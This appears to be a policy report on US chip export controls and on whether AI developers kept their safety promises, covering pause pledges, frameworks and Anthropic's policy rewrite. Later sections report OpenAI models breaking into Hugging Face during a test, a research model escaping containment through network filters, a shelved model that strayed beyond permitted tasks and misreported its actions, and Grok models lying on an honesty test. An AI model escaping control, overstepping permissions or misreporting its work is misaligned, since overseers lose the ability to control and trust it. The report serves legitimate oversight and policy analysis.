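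The administration had tightened another part of the rule the day before. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls on physical exports did not clearly prevent. A data centre now needs licensed chips if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences for most sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, notes that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

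In early December 2026, the most advanced American chips remain off limits to China. H200 licences are still available in principle, but Nvidia isn't using the ones it has. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". The trade truce runs only until January. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two governments left technology restrictions for the next round of talks.

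### Is the rule negotiable, or only adjustable?

Critics say the administration waives a security rule when the offer is good enough. They argue that a 25% payment to the US Treasury does not make the H200 less useful to the Chinese army, and that if the chip would not help that army, the government had no security reason to ban it. On this view, China has learned that withholding rare earths works and will do it again, and allies have learned that their companies may be giving up sales for a principle that Washington will waive for Nvidia.

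The administration's defenders reply that a fixed limit on a fast-moving technology soon becomes arbitrary. Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and its better chips stayed banned. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China older chips would keep the country dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing alternatives.

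Whether the H200 decision was consistent depends partly on the principle used to judge it. Letting China buy chips a generation or so behind fits a policy of staying ahead by a steady margin, but it is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". A new administration can choose a different principle, but outsiders can only hold it to one it has stated.

Some export controls are meant to be traded. Governments often impose sanctions so that they can lift them when the other side changes its behaviour, and a restriction that nobody could relax would be useless in a negotiation. By that standard, the autumn 2025 exchange succeeded, since China suspended its rare-earth rule. But the 2022 chip rule was meant to keep a capability away from the Chinese military, and it named no concession that would end it. A government that wants to trade some controls without weakening the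 others could say at the start which ones are negotiable.

Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule looks like an ordinary change of policy, because the government was new, the rule had not yet bound anyone, and many partners disliked it. The H20 decision looks much more like a sale, because the administration halted exports on security grounds, allowed them again three months later without publishing a new assessment of the danger, and then set a price for permission.

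The H200 falls in between. The January rule set a performance limit and conditions that others can examine. But Trump had announced the sales and the fee five weeks earlier, citing jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The revenue can't have been much of a motive for a government of this size, since 25% of $2.4 billion is only $600 million. Nvidia's lobbying and good relations with Beijing probably mattered more.

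The argument about dependence has also held up poorly so far. It works only if China buys the chips, and in January 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" them (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher who thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chip industry.

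The months before the November 2026 rule weaken the case that it showed the administration putting security first, even though it came out just as Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Caputo and Curi's sources say that Trump had approved action against suspected smuggling in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick's department held it up each time. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war. His department denied part of this account. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump himself suggested Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The department finally acted during a scandal over Nvidia's links to a company suspected of diverting chips, when even an opportunist would probably have acted.

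China's reaction suggests that it sees the controls as part of a bargain. Its Foreign Ministry complains in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) that the new rule runs counter to "common understandings" between China and the United States. China would have less reason to say this if it expected the controls to depend only on American security needs, though it might still say it for effect.

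There is less evidence about the allies. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan appears to have dropped its equipment controls because of the H20 or H200. Both have their own security reasons for the controls, and Washington has not offered to sell China the machines they cover, so Washington's reputation on equipment may be partly separate from its reputation on chips. But ABC News reports that US senators, who evidently don't expect persuasion to be enough, have proposed a bill to compel the two countries to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

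### Firms that obey the letter of the rule

When a limit is precise, a company knows exactly how good a product it may sell. The 2022 rule covered only chips that reached two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for how fast they exchange data with other chips. The performance threshold was 4,800 on the official scale, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia got its two best chips under the second threshold by slowing only their connections.

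| Chip | Processing performance | How it stood under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Slower connections, so allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Slower connections, so allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Just under a 2023 threshold of 2,400; needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Eligible for case-by-case review from January 2026, when the limit for review was 21,000 |

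All of this was legal, but it defeated much of the rule's purpose. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models at the end of 2024. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the threshold for connections and added one for a chip's performance relative to its area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates slowly but has very fast memory, so it is good at running models that are already trained.

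Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, told chip companies that December that if they redesigned a chip to get around the technical limit and enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She was asking them to follow the principle behind the limit as well as the limit itself. A firm could reasonably object that it can't design a product around a principle that only the government interprets. When the government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. Firms that expect such changes have less reason to follow the spirit of a rule and more reason to sell quickly and lobby.

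Renting chips abroad raises the same difficulty. Many operators thought it was lawful, and US lawmakers who wanted to ban it said the existing rules did not cover it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

### Firms that break it

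Smuggling and unlicensed sales are ordinary breaches of export controls. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling after a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s, using false paperwork. The Justice Department announced the case on 8 December 2025 and stressed the danger to national security. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The two decisions are legally compatible, since licensed sales come with conditions that smuggling evades, but together they made it harder to believe that the chip itself is dangerous.

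The case that led to the November 2026 scandal is unresolved. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department began looking into it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

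Three settled cases allow a rough comparison of how the authorities treat firms that report themselves and firms that don't.

| Company and date of settlement | Unlicensed sales | Penalty | Reported itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | No |
| GlobalFoundries, November 2024 | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Cadence, July 2025 | About $45 million | Over $140 million | No |

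Seagate sold 7.4 million hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and 2021. Its main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei because they read a new American rule as forbidding it. Seagate read the rule differently and took the business. The competitors were in much the same position as an AI developer that holds back a model while a rival releases one. In another case, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, sold to a Chinese military university, and some employees concealed the customer's identity by using other names. Cadence pleaded guilty to a criminal charge.

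GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, sent 74 shipments to a blacklisted company, then reported them and blamed a data-entry error. Its penalty was about 3% of the value of the sales, compared with 27% for Seagate and more than 300% for Cadence. The Commerce Department said it had reduced the penalty substantially because GlobalFoundries had come forward and cooperated. The department's guidelines make such reductions a general practice. In less serious cases, a fine starts at no more than the value of the sale, or half that if the firm disclosed the breach itself, and officials can reduce it further for a clean record and a working compliance programme.

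Disclosure cannot explain the whole gap in penalties. Firms that have made an honest mistake are also the most likely to report it, and a company whose employees disguised a customer would have faced a heavy penalty even if it had come forward. The 50% cut to the starting penalty is probably a better guide to how much disclosure helps a firm. Even that cut may not persuade a firm to report a violation if it thinks nobody will find out.

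## Which safety promises have AI developers kept and which have they broken?

Unlike export controls, most of AI developers' safety promises carry no official penalty for breaking them, and no public body keeps a full record of whether developers kept them. The evidence comes from academic researchers, watchdog groups, journalists, former employees and the companies' own documents. Many of these people and groups are looking for failures, so their findings are a better guide to how developers break promises than to how often they do.

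### What developers promised in 2023 and 2024

Companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 made eight promises. They would have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would also share information about risks, guard the weights of unreleased models and reward people who reported flaws. The other four promises, which concerned public trust, were to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, report what models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign.

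The first seven signatories limited these promises to models more powerful than the industry's best. A company that stayed just behind the leaders could have argued that the promises did not apply to it. For companies that signed in September 2023 or later, the promises covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, not all of them White House signatories, made a more demanding promise. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France the following February, setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The Seoul text made no exception for what competitors might do, but it let each company choose its own thresholds.

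### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examines whether companies kept the promises they made in 2023. Four researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 items, and the whole team settled the rest.

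OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Companies did best on promises that took little effort to keep. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The promise about AI-generated pictures and sound scored 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that produced either, so most of them met it without doing anything.

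Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to match its scores for individual companies.) The next-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let officials test their models.

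A zero means that the researchers found no proof in the company's publications that it had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a firm might guard its weights well but say little about it for good security reasons. High marks can also mislead. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, but in August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them.

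The scores also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Good compliance may partly reflect who chose to sign, as with the governments that accepted the IMF's Article VIII.

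### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than promises. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey of the companies.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Overall index grade, July 2026 | Index grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | B− |
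| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | C+ |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

The institute campaigns for stronger controls on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

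A developer can also get a low safety grade without having broken a promise. DeepSeek has no published framework, but it did not promise one in Seoul. Mistral and Z.ai did promise one, and according to the index neither had published one by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. These are among the industry's clearest broken promises, but they have attracted much less attention than disputes over the wording of published frameworks.

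The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. This is their most important finding for the credibility of promises.

### Computing power for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given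 it anything close to 20%.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. When US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman said it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This wording is broader than the 2023 pledge, which was for research on a problem that no product yet had. Company-wide safety work can also include testing and filtering that any product needs. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept either commitment.

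The pledge also set no schedule, so for a while OpenAI could have said that the computing power was still to come. That became hard to argue when it disbanded the team after less than a year.

### xAI's deadline and its limit on lying

xAI signed the Seoul commitments too. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what followed, using the findings of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. By the February 2025 deadline xAI had published only a draft consisting largely of placeholders. A fuller version came out six months late.

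In that version, xAI set an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act for their users, as coding models do.

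A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, which was within xAI's limit. With a precise threshold, as with the performance limits on Nvidia's chips, a developer knows exactly how far it can go without breaking the rule. But the threshold also let outsiders see within a week that xAI had released an earlier model that was well over the limit.

### Does the rule cover this model?

In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

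The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that for seven days people had used an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google may well have tested the model properly, but outsiders had only its word for this. Either way, it is hard to deny that a score more than twice as high is a material increase in performance.

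OpenAI had a similar dispute the same month over GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

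OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI did mean what it said it meant, the safeguards would depend on an ability it could not reliably measure.

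A third dispute began in September 2026 and remains open. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's new AI safety law. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework requires OpenAI to assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

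OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI assessed the models under the older framework, but the Midas Project says this does not cover loss of control. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them. The omission is harder to excuse because OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment in July.

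Kreps argued that a firm can build a reputation for following a principle only if outsiders can check afterwards whether it did so. In each of these disputes, the developer wrote the rule, interpreted it and held most of the evidence. No independent body existed to settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

### Promises that changed before they were needed

In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind promised to pause deployment or development, or add further precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, later versions effectively voided this promise, and Meta also backed away from its pledge to pause.

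OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revision lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The announcement is useful because it would let outsiders see when OpenAI had used this escape clause.

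But if every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it. The Seoul promise also makes no exception for rivals' behavior, so a company could follow its revised framework exactly and still break the promise it made to governments there.

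Companies rewrote their promises about military work too. After thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google published principles in 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly, it said, because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required certifications, and many observers expected Amazon to win, so Google's expected loss was much less than $10 billion. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons work, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November.

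A company that announces a new policy is more open than one that quietly ignores its old policy, and it may have good reasons for the change. In both cases, people who relied on the old promise lose its protection.

### A paused training run and a cancelled model

Several news reports in August 2026 said that OpenAI had paused a large training run for safety reasons. OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, confirms that the company slowed down and gives two reasons. In July, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework.

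OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs continued, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the pause was consistent with a promise OpenAI had already published.

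OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models also came at an awkward time for the company. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) says that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

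Some outsiders doubted OpenAI's motives, asking how anybody could verify that the company had strengthened its systems and whether "paused for safety" might become a respectable excuse for a training run that was going badly. The monitoring expense makes it less likely that the pause was purely for publicity, though that figure is also OpenAI's own estimate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and rated it Critical. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI decides whether they are.

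On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filters. OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*). Eight days later it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

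OpenAI's decision resembles the earlier example of a developer that held back a finished model. In that example, an observer's belief that the developer was principled rose from 30% to 68%, assuming an opportunist would have held the model back only 20% of the time. But after the escapes in July and September, even an opportunist might have feared the lawsuits and embarrassment that a deceptive model could bring. If an opportunist would have held the model back 60% of the time, the observer's estimate rises only to 42%.

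This case carries less weight for two other reasons. OpenAI's framework mainly sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, not deception, so the company was applying an internal standard that outsiders could not have held it to. The delay was also fairly short, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Still, OpenAI chose not to release the model, even though it could have done so with a few warnings and probably faced no penalty for breaking a promise.

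### How the cases sort

| What happened to the promise | Cases |
|---|---|
| Kept when cheap | All 16 White House signatories described their models' capabilities; Meta published a framework just before the Seoul deadline |
| Kept when costly | OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra; Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon bid in 2018 |
| Reinterpreted | Google's evaluation of Deep Think; OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and its missing risk tiers |
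| Rewritten | Pledges by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to stop whatever rivals did; their limits on military work |
| Broken | OpenAI's computing power for superalignment; xAI's deadline and honesty limit; the frameworks that Mistral and Z.ai promised in Seoul |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The missing risk tiers would count as a breach if a court agreed with the Midas Project. xAI would say it merely interpreted its honesty limit, but that limit counts as broken here because the rule, as Gallagher reports it, had no exception for coding models.

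Developers in this record rarely defy a rule openly. They usually argue that it did not apply, or change it before it applies. This suggests that they care somewhat about their reputation, since a company that did not care what people thought would not bother to explain itself. It also means that the threat of losing trust protects safety less than it might, because a vague rule or a revised policy lets a company keep much of its reputation without doing what it originally promised.

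The kind of promise is a better guide to whether it will be kept than which company made it. Developers have mostly kept promises to publish something, but they have been much less reliable about promises to hold back a finished model or to divert scarce computing power from products. The companies themselves are hard to sort into committed types and opportunists. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study and made the two largest sacrifices of 2026, but it also abandoned its superalignment pledge and faces the most serious unresolved allegation.

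OpenAI made both of its 2026 sacrifices after public embarrassments. By then another incident would have harmed it more than usual, so keeping its promises may have been in its interest, as the temptation condition would predict. If that explains its caution, the caution could fade as people forget the incidents. The incidents may also have changed what its managers believed about the danger, in which case the caution might last longer.

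Kept promises are probably undercounted. A watchdog can spot a missing document, but outsiders may never hear that a company delayed a model because it failed a test. OpenAI didn't confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google, Meta and xAI may have made similar decisions in private, which would earn them little credit because outsiders can't see them.

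### Has anybody treated a company differently because of its record?

The clearest reactions came from employees. Within weeks of leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. These employees had relied on the company's promises more than most people and could see more of its conduct. Their reaction fits Averell Schmidt's finding that breaking a treaty does the most damage among the partners who were let down.

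There is little sign that customers choose a developer for its record of keeping promises. Anthropic has the best grade in the safety index and more revenue than OpenAI, but its models also compete on quality and price. Its sales grew quickly even after it weakened its own policy in February 2026. The investor complaints that 刘 describes were about OpenAI's slow growth, not its safety promises.

Governments have mostly responded to what a model can do or whom it has harmed. In mid-2026 the US government restricted access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI over national security concerns (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Anthropic was not exempted despite its better grade. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain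 ground*). The Pentagon did treat Anthropic differently over a stated principle, but it did so by punishing the company for refusing to give up limits on military use.

Legislators have come closer to treating a broken promise as an offence in itself. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no penalty followed.

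Public grading may itself have a small effect on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Few companies showed any interest at first, but five of the nine answered the latest survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all graded D− or F, did not respond.

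## What does Anthropic's record of kept and withdrawn promises show?

Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish a frontier safety framework, and the original version contained an unusually plain promise to stop. The company kept part of that promise in 2025 and withdrew the rest in February 2026. In the same week it refused a demand from the Pentagon at considerable risk to its business, and that November it delayed work on its next model. These acts are a good test of how much observers can learn from a mixed record.

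### The pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) called the framework its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that would substantially raise the risk of someone causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These models would need much stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

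Other passages made this commitment sound firm. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected most changes to the policy to be "incremental", and could imagine loosening it substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that competitors were just as dangerous, writing that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pledge to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

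The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the pledge but added an escape clause in a footnote. The clause would apply if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. Because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. A careless competitor was enough to trigger this exception, whereas the 2023 one had required something like a rogue state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

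### The part that Anthropic kept

In May 2025 Anthropic decided that it could no longer make a good case that its newest model would not help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. It had not shown that the model would help, but doubt was enough under the policy, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, separate AI models that scan questions and answers and block dangerous ones.

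Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic and later led its rewrite, thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Many departments had to help: engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. Most of these people had more urgent work, but a published requirement gave them a reason to do this too.

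Keeping this part of the promise was only modest evidence of principle, because an opportunist might have done the same. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had introduced the safeguards "at reasonable costs", and failing to introduce them would have embarrassed a company that markets itself as careful.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it. It amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the footnote had excluded only insiders working for a state. In 2023 the company had also promised to define tests for ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. It named further danger thresholds in March 2025, but in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

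Anthropic reported some lapses that outsiders could hardly have found. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) records that in the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. It judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. An opportunist would lose little by admitting faults this small, so the admissions are better evidence of the company's record-keeping than of what it would do under pressure.

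### What the 2026 version removed and added

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares it with its predecessor. The main differences are these.

| Subject | Before | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or hold the model back, unless the footnote on rivals applies | No general promise to pause |
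| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at a later safety level | An industry recommendation, with research projects at Anthropic |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Reports on risk | Summaries when a model came out | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
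| Future safety work | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A published Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals, which are not binding |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore listed what it thought the whole industry should do, but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". By its own account, no rival had triggered its escape clause, so Anthropic was not using that clause when it withdrew the promise. The promise had not yet forced the company to give anything up.

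Some conditional promises to delay remain in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise requires it to wait in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the case that most worries people.

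Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead. In both versions, Anthropic itself judges what its rivals are doing. In April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

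### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky defends the change partly by arguing that the old pledge distorted judgements of risk. He saw no way to protect a model from a determined state within a couple of years except by halting development, perhaps for a long time. Concluding that a model had crossed the next threshold would therefore have meant calling for that halt, which gave the company a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. The thresholds were vague enough to allow this. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this decision relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". This does not show that the company misjudged the model, though it did have an incentive to decide as it did.

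Karnofsky also argues that the policy was always open to revision, and that he never saw a voluntary pause as one of its main aims. It was meant to push companies to build safeguards and to give legislators tested rules to impose on everyone. The nonprofit METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, had proposed from the start an escape clause for companies whose rivals were careless. Legislators never passed the laws that would have made rivals match Anthropic's safeguards. He concludes that firm promises about a fast-changing technology are harder to get right than he had thought, and that ambitious but achievable goals work better.

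Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness. But he was not at the company when it made the pledge, and even his critics agree that he had always described such policies in these looser terms.

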